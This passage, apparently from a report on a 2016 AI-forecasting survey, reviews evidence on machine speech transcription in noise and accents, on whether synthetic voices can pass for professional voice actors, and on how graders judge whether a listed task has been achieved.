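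Aldholmi also describes an experiment that comes closer to the 2016 wording. It compared four systems with human listeners on the foreign-accented English of second-language speakers, in speech-shaped noise. Only the large version of Whisper matched or beat people, and only when the noise was fairly mild. Whisper is no longer among the most accurate systems, so a current model might do better.

Aldholmi's own experiment mixed 40 Arabic sentences with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. The listeners were 20 students with normal hearing and sight, 10 blind people and 10 people with hearing loss. They could all replay each sentence as often as they liked. At +10 dB the students were 95% accurate and Whisper was above 90%. At −10 dB the students fell to 60% and Whisper to 55%, while the blind listeners scored 85% and those with hearing loss 25%. The difference between Whisper and the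 students was not statistically significant.

However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. At −10 dB it gives the students a WER of 40% overall, but 32% on commands and 18% on questions, which would average 25% because there were 20 sentences of each kind. The exact numbers therefore deserve little weight, but the spread between groups is still useful because "a typical human" covers people whose hearing in noise varies a great deal.

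### Accents and dialects

Current systems make more mistakes with non-native accents, though the size of the gap varies. Ayllon and colleagues at the voice company Hume AI tested 40 systems on 230 clips of English from online videos, ten for each of 23 accents. Every system they single out did worse on non-native speakers, by between 2.15 percentage points (ElevenLabs' Scribe) and 8.04 (AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro). The ten best systems had error rates of 4.38% to 6.96% on native English, and 6.58% to 12.96% on the English of places such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines.

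*CARB* (2026) reports a similar pattern for short spoken answers. Error rates were roughly twice as high for speakers with heavy accents as for native speakers. About 40% of the accented answers that human tutors had accepted contained at least one error when Whisper transcribed them, and the other models tested did worse. People clearly understood many answers that the models got wrong, though a tutor can accept an answer without catching every word. Error rates were also highest for single words, which give a system no context.

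The gap isn't universal. Microsoft's Phi-4 transcribed Indian speakers almost as well as Australian speakers in *PAREDA*, a collection of discussions about language research. Its word error rate was 8.96% for Indian speakers and 8.62% for Australian speakers, according to the dataset's 2026 paper.

Dialects of other languages can be far harder to transcribe. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven systems on 20 clips of Emirati Arabic and found word error rates between 48.8% and 61.8%, compared with 2.6% to 14.3% on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. Some of the Emirati errors may be differences in spelling, because Arabic dialects have no standard written form. When the team counted wrong characters instead of wrong words, the Emirati error rates fell to between 15% and 27%.

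None of these studies had typical listeners transcribe the same clips for comparison. Unfamiliar accents are harder for people too, so a machine can do worse on one accent than another and still match a typical listener on both.

### Text that nobody said

Systems also sometimes produce fluent text with no basis in the audio, an error people rarely make. According to the University of Zurich's account of Patman and Chodroff's experiment, listeners who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment, while Whisper tended to fill the gap, sometimes with completely wrong information. Plausible inventions are harder for a reader to spot than fragments, which are visibly incomplete.

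Transcription models can produce text even when nobody is speaking. Mansoor and colleagues ran several versions of Whisper on ten clips of silence or background noise. OpenAI's version for transcribing whole files produced text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." OpenAI's newer streaming version produced none. WER can't measure this failure because the reference for a silent clip has no words, so the formula would divide by zero.

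One remedy is to run a speech detector first and discard any audio it doesn't classify as speech. When the team did this with a self-hosted copy of Whisper, the model stopped inventing text, but the detector also discarded much of the quiet speech, and the WER on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. With a different detector, the WER was only 10.7%, though Whisper still invented text on two of the ten clips. Most of the increase in errors on whispered messages therefore came from the choice of detector.

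### Results in 2025 and 2026

The best-known public ranking is the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, which averages each system's WER over collections of audiobooks, parliamentary speeches, talks, podcasts, meetings and financial calls. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of 27 March 2026, in which Cohere's Transcribe led with 5.42% and the original Whisper Large v3 had 7.44%. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that by November the best average was about 4.4%, with about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. These rates resemble those of the professionals in the Switchboard dispute, but the recordings are different, and the leaderboard compares systems only with each other.

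Error rates are much higher in noise. Ayllon and colleagues collected online videos in which one person speaks over music or over sounds such as traffic, crowds and restaurants. The ten best systems had error rates of 2.63% to 3.96% over music but 12.46% to 19.51% over the other sounds. At least three people checked every reference transcript, but they started from a machine-generated draft, which may have favoured systems that make the same mistakes as the one that produced it.

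Distance from the microphone also makes transcription harder. In October and November 2026, Mansoor and colleagues tested their eleven systems on 100 sentences from audiobooks, which other researchers had played aloud in a room and recorded again with a distant microphone. On the original recordings, the systems had error rates of 2.1% to 4.3%. The distant microphone raised these to between 4.2% and 10.5% in a quiet room. With a television on, the range was 10.3% to 50.4%, and with several people talking in the background, it was 38.7% to 94.9%.

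Most of the errors against background talk were missing words, and few systems added much text of their own. Gemini returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips, which the team scored as empty transcripts. All the systems had to transcribe the speech as it arrived, whereas the 2016 task would let them process a finished recording. The team, which works for a dictation software company, didn't measure how many words a person would catch in the same recordings, so a rate of 38.7%, though poor by ordinary standards, might still be better than a typical listener's.

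Specialised training can help with competing voices. *Xiaomi-CocktailASR-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built to follow one chosen speaker while others talk, which general speech recognisers can't reliably do. Its error rate on artificial mixtures of two voices was 2.90%, compared with 5.40% for the best earlier system of its kind. Two clean recordings added together are easier to transcribe than speech in a crowded room, but the result is relevant because the survey asks what is feasible, whether or not it is already on sale.

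In the CHiME challenges, researchers compete on more realistic recordings, mainly of conversation picked up by distant microphones. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews 32 entries from the seventh and eighth rounds, which covered meetings and other settings. One task in the ninth round, described by Sutherland, Kuebert and colleagues in *CHiME-9 ECHI* (2026), used four-way conversations in a noisy cafeteria, recorded through smart glasses and hearing-aid microphones. Its aim was to make the speech clearer for people, not to transcribe it. The best entries succeeded in tests with listeners, but the automatic measures did not predict the listeners' ratings.

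### Whether the task is met

The experiment on second-language English that Aldholmi summarises is the only one here that combines all the elements of the 2016 wording. The others each leave something out:

| Test | Several accents | Background noise | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues; Saon and colleagues | Not compared | None added | Professional transcribers |
| de Oliveira and colleagues | No, mostly American | Yes | 20 listeners |
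| Aldholmi, Arabic | Not compared | Yes | 20 typical listeners and 20 others |
| Ayllon and colleagues, accents | Yes, 23 | Not compared | None |
| Ayllon and colleagues, noise | Not compared | Yes | None |
| Mansoor and colleagues, distant microphone | Not compared | Yes | None |

The best models can probably do this task for English in moderate noise. In the test by de Oliveira and colleagues, listeners got 14.4% of words wrong and the two best models 5% to 6%. The results of Ayllon and colleagues suggest that a non-native accent multiplies a good system's errors by about 1.5 to 2. If that also holds in noise, the models would get at most about 12% of words wrong on accented speech, still less than the listeners' 14.4% on mostly American speech. People would presumably do worse on accented speech too. This estimate is weaker evidence than a single experiment would be, because it combines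 two sets of recordings and the multiplier comes from clips that the researchers didn't choose for their noise.

The case that transcription systems match a typical listener is much weaker in severe noise. In pub noise, Whisper lost its advantage over human listeners, and it matched them on second-language English only when the noise was mild. Current systems miss a large share of the words when a distant microphone picks up several background voices, and nobody has shown that typical listeners do as badly. The task's wording doesn't specify the level or kind of noise, which helps to explain why people disagree about whether this milestone has been met.

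The task description doesn't name a language either. If "human speech" includes Emirati Arabic, the evidence suggests that AI systems fail the task, since every system had trouble with it even without added noise. To judge this fairly, Emirati listeners would need to transcribe the same clips, and the reference transcript would need to allow more than one spelling.

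## Voice acting: reading a passage so that an expert cannot tell

The voice-acting task on the 2016 list requires a system to work from a written passage, match a professional voice actor, and fool an expert listener. Published tests usually relax at least two of these requirements. In a typical test, people recruited online hear single sentences and compare a synthetic voice with recordings of ordinary speakers, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well a system would do the task.

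Reading from text is hard because the text leaves much of the delivery to the reader. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, points out that a speaker can stress any of the three words in "I like apples", and the text doesn't specify which. Some systems learn an average way of saying each sentence, which may not be how any person would say it. Others choose at random among plausible readings, which makes their speech more likely to resemble a person's but also less predictable, so a good first reading doesn't guarantee a good second one. Requiring written input also excludes voice conversion, in which a person performs the passage and software replaces the voice, because a person does the acting.

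### What a voice actor adds

Voice acting takes more than pronouncing every word correctly. According to *Who cares about artificial intelligence?* (Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues, 2026), narrators of literary audiobooks vary pitch, tone, rhythm and tempo to create atmosphere, convey emotion and distinguish the characters. *Speech-DRAME* (2025), a framework for rating spoken role-play, compares professional voice actors with amateurs. The professionals scored higher on control of pitch, rhythm and stress, with less variation between them. They also conveyed emotions more accurately and kept a character's voice and traits more consistent. The gap was smaller in how well the performance fitted the story.

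Longer texts are also harder to perform. The narrator of a novel has to give a minor character the same voice in chapter nine as in chapter two, and read the earlier scenes with enough restraint that the climax stands out. A system could read every sentence acceptably and still fail at this, and a test made of ten-second clips would not detect the failure. The 2016 task specifies only a "written passage", which could be a paragraph or a whole chapter.

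### Ratings and discrimination tests

The most common measure of synthetic speech is the mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners rate each recording from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the researchers average the ratings. In a side-by-side version, the comparative mean opinion score (CMOS), listeners hear two recordings of a sentence and rate how much better or worse one is than the other, usually from −3 to +3. In MUSHRA, listeners rate several versions from 0 to 100, with a reference recording for comparison.

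All of these measure quality or preference. A listener may find a synthetic voice more pleasant than a human one and still immediately recognize it as synthetic. A discrimination test is closer to the 2016 wording, because the listener has to say whether a recording is human, or pick the human one from a pair. If half the recordings are human, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

A score near 50% is easy to misread, especially in a small test. Suppose an expert hears 20 pairs of recordings, in which an actor and a machine read the same passage, and has to pick the machine in each pair. An expert who hears no difference will get about 10 right. The chance of getting 14 or more right by guessing is about 6%, and the chance of 15 or more is about 2%, so by the usual 5% standard the expert needs 15 to show they can tell the machine from the actor.

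Now suppose the expert does hear a difference, but a faint one, and picks correctly 60% of the time. This expert will average 12 out of 20 and reach 15 only 13% of the time. The test would miss a real ability in about seven cases out of eight. More trials help:

| Trials | Correct answers needed | Chance that a listener who is right 60% of the time reaches that number | Plausible true accuracy after a score of exactly half |
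|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 30% to 70% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | 40% to 60% |
| 160 | 91 | 81% | 42% to 58% |
| 400 | 217 | 99% | 45% to 55% |

The last column matters most for a claim that experts can't tell. That claim needs evidence that their accuracy is close to 50%, and failing to show that it's higher isn't enough. Even 400 trials don't rule out an accuracy of 55%. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If all 400 feature the same actor, they mostly show how well the machine imitates that actor.

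### Reports of human parity

Developers have reported near-human speech since at least 2017, when listeners gave Google's Tacotron 2 a mean opinion score of 4.53, against 4.58 for professional recordings. In 2022 a Microsoft team reported a comparative mean opinion score of −0.01 for NaturalSpeech against human recordings, which was not a statistically significant difference. VALL-E 2, a Microsoft system from 2024, imitates a voice from a short sample. Its developers claimed human parity (Müller and Choong, 2026, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*), based on listeners' ratings of naturalness and of similarity to the original speaker. These were important advances in sound quality, but the listeners rated mostly short, neutral utterances and were not chosen for their knowledge of acting.

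A system can beat a human reader in such ratings and still be taken for human less often. In *The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), 135 native speakers of American English heard recordings one at a time and judged whether each voice was human. The team calls the share of recordings taken for human the "human fooling rate". StyleTTS2, an openly available system, had already been tested on LJSpeech, a collection of one person's readings of non-fiction. Its published CMOS there is +0.28, which means that raters slightly preferred it to the human reader. On the same collection, listeners in the 2025 study took StyleTTS2 for human 61% of the time, against 78% for the real recordings.

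The team offers two explanations. Raters who have a reference recording may reward similarity to it and overlook faint digital artefacts. Many standard collections contain rather monotonous human speech, which is easy to match. Adding more raters would not fix either problem.

Varadhan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Expresso, a collection of expressive, conversational speech by professional voice actors. They gave each system a sample of one of two actors' voices to imitate. Listeners judged the real actors to be human 70.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% for PlayHT and 69.9% for ElevenLabs, both commercial systems, with margins of error of about four points. The best openly available system scored 50.3%. This is probably the strongest published evidence that machines can match voice actors. However, the listeners were members of the public, and they never heard an actor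 and a machine side by side.

Most of these systems also imitated a voice from a brief sample, without further training. The 2016 survey is about what a leading lab could build in a year, and such a lab could record an actor for weeks. When Varadhan and colleagues trained the weakest open system on about 40 hours of Expresso-style speech, its fooling rate rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. The best open system gained only two points, so extra recordings don't guarantee success.

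### Listeners and cloned voices

In 2023 ordinary listeners could still identify most synthetic speech; the 529 people tested in *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) spotted 73% of it. More recent studies have tested better systems, often using clones, which are synthetic copies of a particular person's voice.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), 300 people judged clips of 220 speakers and their ElevenLabs clones. The clips averaged about five seconds. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) also used ElevenLabs, with 40 human voices and 50 listeners per experiment. Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about real speech and the output of 138 systems.

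| Study and type of synthetic speech | Listeners | Real speech judged human | Synthetic speech judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 300 | 67% | 39% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 1,768 in the whole study | 64% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones, first test | 50 | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones, second test | 50 | 72% | 70% |
| Varadhan and colleagues, ElevenLabs on actors' voices | 135 in the whole study | 71% | 70% |

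Both columns are necessary, because a listener who calls everything human will miss every fake without having worse hearing than anyone else. Researchers often combine the two figures into d′ (d-prime), which measures how well listeners separate the two kinds of recording regardless of which answer they favour:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of human voices listeners call human, F is the share of synthetic voices they call human, and z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. In the first test by Lavan and colleagues, H was 0.62 and F was 0.58. Since z(0.62) is 0.305 and z(0.58) is 0.202, d′ is about 0.10. An unbiased listener with that score would be right about 52% of the time. The second test gave a d′ of 0.13, which is still tiny but statistically distinguishable from zero.

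How the clips were prepared probably explains much of the difference between studies. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from every recording, human and synthetic, and regenerated clips with obvious faults. They based each clone on about four minutes of speech. Barrington and colleagues left breaths and background noise in and cloned each voice from only two of the speaker's recordings. Some of their listeners relied on breathing or background noise, although background noise was a poor guide overall. Cleaning the recordings makes the comparison of voices fairer, but a voice actor's breathing is part of the performance, and an expert might learn a lot from it.

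Whether listeners call a voice human also depends on the other voices in the test. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human recordings in two experiments. Listeners judged 81% of them human when they were mixed with generic AI voices, which copied no particular person, and 62% when they were mixed with clones. Public suspicion seems to have grown too. In a similar game in 2021, players recognised 72.7% of real recordings, compared with 64.1% in the newer one, while their accuracy on fakes barely changed. A fixed target, such as fooling 70% of listeners, would therefore mean different things in different years. Comparing the machine with actors in the same session largely avoids this problem.

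*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) reports that 47 people who marked the parts of each recording that sounded artificial detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels. This result needs careful interpretation because the scoring divided each recording into windows of a fifth of a second and counted every unmarked window of synthetic speech as an error. A listener who distrusted the whole voice but marked only one odd word would be scored wrong on nearly every window. The same people rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as expressiveness, so they had probably heard more than their marks suggest.

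Reading from a script seems to make a speaker harder to judge. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% on scripted clips and 77% on unscripted ones. This favours the machine in the 2016 task, which involves reading a passage. But longer clips were easier to judge in their main study, and a whole passage would give an expert much more evidence than a five-second sentence.

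### Acted dialogue and audiobooks

Emotional speech remains difficult for at least some systems. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) had three listeners compare real recordings with clones of the same speech and pick the real one. If the listeners couldn't tell the difference, they would have picked the clone 50% of the time. On recordings of meetings, they picked clones by Qwen3-TTS, a recent open system, in 27% to 36% of pairs, depending on its setup, and clones by the other systems in at most 9%. The comparison was somewhat unfair because only the real recordings had other people talking in the background. But two of the three listeners also found the clones flatter than the actors in a collection of emotional dialogue.

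Conversation is harder still. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and reply aloud, and none passed as human. Listeners also judged a synthetic voice to be human less often than they did real people, even when it performed scripts that closely resembled real conversations. The researchers attribute this to the sound of the voices. The 2016 task doesn't require a system to hold a conversation, but the system may have to perform one when reading from a novel.

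Audiobook studies come closer to the task because they use professional narrators. Ahrens-Schwabe and colleagues played literary excerpts to regular audiobook listeners and found only "minute" differences between their ratings of AI voices and of professional actors. The result was the same for passages with direct speech, where a narrator has to play a character. However, listeners could rate AI and human voices similarly and still be able to tell them apart.

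Researchers in two larger studies asked listeners whether the narrator was human. In one, Edison Research at SSRS played a science-fiction thriller to two groups, one hearing a professional narrator and the other an AI version. Of those who heard the AI version, 61% thought it was human, compared with 65% for the real narrator. Edison reports elsewhere that the survey had 1,005 participants, so with about 500 in each group, the true gap could be anything from 2 points in the AI's favour to 10 points in the narrator's. The AI version also used a different voice for each character, while the human narrator performed alone. Listeners preferred the AI version for scenes with several characters and the human for exposition. Exposition gives the fairer comparison of one reader with another. Spoken, the company that makes the AI version, commissioned the study.

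Radio Ink's *Study* (2026) describes a similar blind test with 1,326 weekly radio listeners. Of those who heard a professional voice actor read two short announcements, 59% judged the voice human, as did 55% of those who heard an AI version. Listeners rated the two voices about equally on energy, credibility and most other qualities, but 33% called the actor funny and 26% called the AI funny. With so many qualities compared, that gap could easily have arisen by chance, though an actor might also add comic timing.

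None of this tests a whole book. The German study *AI Voices and The Audiobook* used one-minute excerpts, and each listener heard four. *Audiobook-CC* (2025) had people rate entire chapters, but its side-by-side tests compared the new system with other speech systems, not with a human narrator.

Publishers can use synthetic narration before it becomes undetectable. Cox (2026), in *Who is Narrating the Future?*, reports that the audiobook industry is adopting AI more widely, though with reservations. In the Edison survey, 46% of those who had heard the AI version said they would buy such an audiobook even after learning how Spoken had made it, against 49% for human narration. This is evidence that listeners accept the product, which is a different standard from being unable to detect it, because they may buy a book in a voice they recognise as synthetic or reject one in a synthetic voice they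 can't recognise. A third of the radio listeners said they would think less of a station for using AI voices.

### Expert listeners

Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Speaker, Not Human* that most listening studies have tested non-experts. Their own study comes closest to testing the kind of expert meant in the 2016 task, since it tested forensic voice examiners, who compare recordings of speakers for the police and courts. Two of the three people who routinely did this work in the Czech Republic judged recordings of public figures, sentence by sentence. In English, they identified 94% of the sentences as fake in recordings made entirely with YourTTS, a 2022 system, and 65% in those made entirely with a 2024 version of ElevenLabs. In Czech, the language of their casework, the figures were 84% and 63%.

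The examiners seem to have done much better than the public on the newer system. Judging by the published scores, 82 ordinary listeners caught only about a third of the ElevenLabs sentences in the same English recordings. But part of the examiners' advantage may come from being readier to call any sentence synthetic. In other recordings, where only one sentence in four was synthetic, they caught 17 of the 18 YourTTS sentences, yet their overall score was lower than the public's, so they must have mistaken many genuine sentences for synthetic ones.

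In the Czech results, the two experts made opposite errors. One accepted all 16 genuine sentences but caught only 4 of the 16 from ElevenLabs. The other caught all 16 ElevenLabs sentences but accepted only 5 of the genuine ones. They were right on 20 and 21 of the 32 sentences, and neither was highly confident of any wrong answer. The sentences came from only four speakers, far too few to judge experts in general. The examiners also specialise in identifying speakers, and a casting director or audiobook producer might notice different things.

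Listeners don't seem to acquire this expertise quickly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training altered listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but didn't help them identify it. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after each round, were 67% accurate in their first five rounds and 71% after fifteen, but accuracy may have risen because the better players kept playing.

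There seems to be no published test in which experts try to tell a machine's reading of a passage from a professional actor's. Such a test would be fairly cheap to run. The organisers would commission perhaps 20 actors to read unpublished passages of several minutes each, some with dialogue and some without, and give the system the same text with no human direction. Actors usually record several takes, so the system could too, as long as it chose among them itself. All the recordings would need the same sound quality and editing, so that experts couldn't identify the machine from room noise.

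The listeners should include people who direct or cast voice actors, as well as phoneticians and speech engineers, who are more likely to notice artefacts. Each would hear an actor and the machine read the same passage, then say which was the machine. A few readings by an older system would serve as a check, because fooling an expert who misses those would show little. Twenty experts judging 20 pairs each would give 400 trials, but the experts and actors would have to vary enough for the result to apply to other experts and actors.

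Even if the experts average near 50%, one of them could still be able to tell reliably. An expert who gets 15 out of 20 right might be that person, but if all 20 experts were guessing, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would score that well. The organisers would have to test any high scorer again with new recordings.

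## Deciding that a task has been done

If twenty experts each judged 20 pairs of recordings and got, say, 212 of the 400 right, somebody would still have to decide whether the machine had done the voice-acting task. That decision depends on six things: the test conditions, the people the machine is compared with, the pass mark, the reliability required, the evidence allowed and the judge. None of the 32 task descriptions on the 2016 list specifies all six, so two careful graders can disagree about the same machine.

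### The parts of a ruling

In the laundry task, a robot has to fold clothes "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", so one that folds perfectly but too slowly fails. The human comparison is unusually definite, though someone would have to time a sample of shop staff to find the median. The description doesn't specify whether the clothes arrive flat or in a heap, how many shirts in a hundred the robot may spoil, or whether a company's edited video is good enough evidence. It also doesn't name a judge, and a shop manager might reject folds that a robotics engineer would accept.

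A change in any one part can reverse the verdict on whether a task has been done. For example, IBM's 2017 transcription system made fewer errors on the Switchboard telephone calls than the professional transcribers Microsoft had measured, but more than the best of those IBM measured.

Whether a task counts as done can depend on the conditions. In April 2026, a remote-controlled robot from the smartphone maker Honor crossed the line first in a robot half-marathon in Beijing, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. The title went to another Honor robot, which took 50 minutes and 26 seconds but found its own way, because the organisers used weighted scoring rules (Associated Press, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*, 2026). Conditions matter in software tests too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a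 set of interactive puzzles without stated rules, but only with a special test setup.

Whether a model passes can depend on what the pass mark requires. In the October 2026 results from First Proof (2026), a foundation that tests AI on research mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems correctly, but reviewers found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions. The model would pass if the mark were five correct proofs, but fail if the five proofs also had to be properly cited.

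Forecasters leave out reliability more often than any other criterion. Suppose a robot folds a shirt properly 70% of the time. It has a 97% chance of passing a test that requires at least one success in three attempts, but a 15% chance of passing one that requires at least nine in ten. The 2016 list mentions reliability for only a few tasks. For instance, the StarCraft system must win at least half its games, and the theorem-proving system must produce publishable results "routinely".

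Judges can disagree even about correctness. After an earlier First Proof round, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave the best model's score as "six or seven" out of ten. First Proof later credited ProofCouncil, a program that calls an AI model many times and checks its work, with nine correct answers, two more than in that earlier round, which implies that its earlier score was seven. The one-problem difference would matter if the pass mark were seven.

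Some organisers set most of the criteria for success in advance. In the competition that Faisal describes, a team had to score at least 85% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles to qualify for the final grand prize. Four teams did so, the best with 91.25%. The fixed threshold makes it clear that those teams passed, although people can still disagree about what the puzzles measure.

### Two gradings from 2023

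The 2016 list had no official judge, so outsiders graded it. Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, ruled on all 32 tasks as of February 2023 and judged that 10 had happened and 22 had not. The ten were:

- grouping images of unfamiliar objects into classes
- making a new video of a scene from a 3D model
- transcribing speech
- sorting very long lists
- writing simple Python code
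- answering factoid questions
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions with no definite answer
- explaining a machine's moves in a game
- playing poker well enough to win the World Series

Levermore gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks achieved, or about a fifth to nearly half of the list. The width reflects doubt about how to read the descriptions and the evidence, not sampling error, since the grading covered every task. The interval extends further above ten than below it, which fits Levermore's remark that the total is probably conservative because laboratories may have achieved some tasks in private.

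Scott Alexander did the second grading in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk* that draws on three judges. Its first table marks 11 tasks as achieved, the ten on Levermore's list plus the high-school history essay. Two later tables mark only nine. They list transcription and the 3D-scene task as not achieved, though the first table says AI achieved them in 2022 and 2021 respectively. The text around the tables doesn't explain either change, so a reader can't tell which verdicts Alexander intended.

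| Task | Levermore | Alexander, first table | Alexander, later tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| School history essay | Not met | Met, 2023 | Met, 2023 |
| Transcription | Met | Met, 2022 | Not met |
| New video from a 3D scene | Met | Met, 2021 | Not met |
| Total met, of 32 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The disagreement over the essay probably comes more from differing standards of evidence than from what ChatGPT could write in early 2023. The 2016 wording requires an essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". Levermore counted only publicly disclosed achievements. Under that rule, a grader needs a documented case of a teacher giving a high mark to an essay written entirely by a machine. Such cases are hard to find because students who submit these essays undetected have good reason to keep quiet. A grader who is allowed to judge the essays directly can read some of ChatGPT's,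 decide that they deserve good marks, and count the task as done immediately.

The graders were not always so strict about evidence. Alexander reports that all three judges passed the poker task because in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat strong players, including a World Series of Poker champion. Pluribus never entered the World Series, so the judges accepted a win elsewhere as proof that it played "well enough". This is sensible, but a grader who inferred success this freely on every task would pass more tasks.

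Graders can also agree that a task has been done when its wording is ambiguous. One task, passed in both gradings, is to write Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. In AI Impacts' wording, the system "is given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. Language models train on public code that contains many copies of quicksort. They pass easily if "given" covers only the user's request, but if it also covers the training data, they have had far more help than the task allows.

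Two verdicts in the ten-task grading changed within days of publication, after a reader objected. StarCraft went from met to unmet because DeepMind's program had beaten nearly all human players but not the very best. The task of explaining a game went from unmet to met. The total stayed at ten, so it didn't reflect either change.

### How short labels change a task

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the researchers who answered the survey saw the full task descriptions. Most later readers see a table with a short label for each task, and the labels often describe a different task from the one in the full description.

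| 2016 wording, condensed | Levermore's label | Alexander's label |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe varied accents in a noisy environment as well as a typical human | "Transcribe as well as humans" | "Transcribe human speech in a variety of accents, as well as a human" |
| Make a recording that an expert listener can't distinguish from a voice actor | "Read aloud better than humans" | Make a recording "indistinguishable from a human" |
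| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | "Fold laundry as well as humans" | "Fold laundry as well as the best humans" |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | "Beat a human in a 5km race" | "Beat the best humans in a 5K race" |
| Build a 3D model from a short video, good enough for a realistic video from another angle | "Generate video from a photograph" | Close to the original |

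Some of Alexander's labels describe an easier task than the 2016 wording does. The transcription label leaves out the noise, and recent models have beaten ordinary listeners at transcribing speech without it, at least for mostly American English. The evidence is much weaker for speech with severe noise. The voice-acting task changes even more, because the 2016 wording requires an expert listener. The public takes the best commercial voices for human about as often as it does professional actors, so these voices come close to satisfying Alexander's label, but they don't yet satisfy the 2016 wording.

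Alexander's laundry label makes the task harder. A robot that folds at the pace of an average shop worker would pass under the original description but fail under the label, since the best folders are presumably much faster than the median. The label also omits speed, so readers could take the task to be easier in that respect.

Levermore's label "Read aloud better than humans" describes a different goal from the 2016 wording. A synthetic narrator that everyone preferred to any human actor would pass under the label but might fail under the 2016 wording, because an expert could pick it out by its quality. Likewise, software that animates a single photograph would satisfy "Generate video from a photograph" without modelling a scene in three dimensions.

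Labels like these don't prove that the graders judged the wrong task. A table needs short labels, and Levermore gave the full descriptions and a justification for each verdict in a separate appendix. Mistakes are more likely later, when someone copies the table without the appendix and compares a label with a new product. The safest remedy is to keep the few words that state the standard, such as "in noise" or "median shop employee", even if the table looks less tidy.

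### Tasks that nobody has tried

The survey's definition of "feasible" creates a further difficulty because it includes tasks that a leading lab could do but never attempts. A task may therefore be feasible even without the public success that would prove it.

To judge which tasks were feasible for AI in early 2022, Levermore checked which ones AI had publicly achieved by February 2023 and treated the rest as not yet feasible in early 2022. The extra year gave a lab that started in early 2022 time to finish. Levermore acknowledges that this method can miss feasible tasks, since a task may be feasible without anyone ever doing it.

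How much the lack of a result reveals depends on how badly people want the result. Let p be the probability that a task is feasible, as judged before looking for results, and let a be the probability that, if it is feasible, somebody has done it and published. If no result has appeared, the probability that the task is feasible becomes

p(1 − a) / (1 − pa)

Suppose a task initially seems 70% likely to be feasible. If many companies are racing to complete it, there might be a 90% chance that someone would have reported a result if it were feasible, and the lack of one lowers the probability of feasibility to 19%. If hardly anyone cares about the task, that chance might be 10%, and the probability of feasibility falls only to 68%. These numbers are illustrative, but the lack of a result should count much more against a task that many people are trying to complete.

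Beating the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, is probably a task of the second kind. A leading lab has little to gain from mastering a mobile game that was popular in 2010, but Alexander, who makes a running joke of AI not having done this by 2023, assumes that AI had failed. The AI Impacts wording mentions an annual Angry Birds competition for AI programs, but the results show what the labs can do only if the labs enter.

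Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem in 2019 by asking about public achievements, but under their rule a task can count as undone for decades because no one is interested in doing it.

A grader who wants to keep the original definition can count a task as feasible, even if no machine has performed it, when a machine has publicly done something plainly harder. The judges of the poker task reasoned roughly this way. This method can go wrong because the grader must judge what is harder, and achievements that look harder to people are not always harder for machines.

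### Seven tasks in December 2026

The rulings below use the 2016 wording. A task counts as "met" if dated public evidence shows a machine doing it under all the stated conditions, or doing something plainly at least as hard. It counts as "unclear" if the evidence doesn't show whether a stated condition was satisfied. It gets no ruling if the only source is a verdict from 2023, because AI has changed too much since then to assume that a "not met" still holds.

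| Task | Ruling for December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km race | Met | Robots beat the human half-marathon record, April 2026 |
| Putnam competition | Met, by inference | Perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad; research problems solved in October 2026 |
| Publishable theorems | Unclear on one condition | AI produces the proofs, but people may be choosing the problems |
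| Folding laundry | No ruling | Not met in the 2023 gradings |
| Top 40 song | No ruling | Not met in the 2023 gradings |
| StarCraft | No ruling | Not met in the 2023 gradings |
| Angry Birds | No ruling | Not met in the 2023 gradings |

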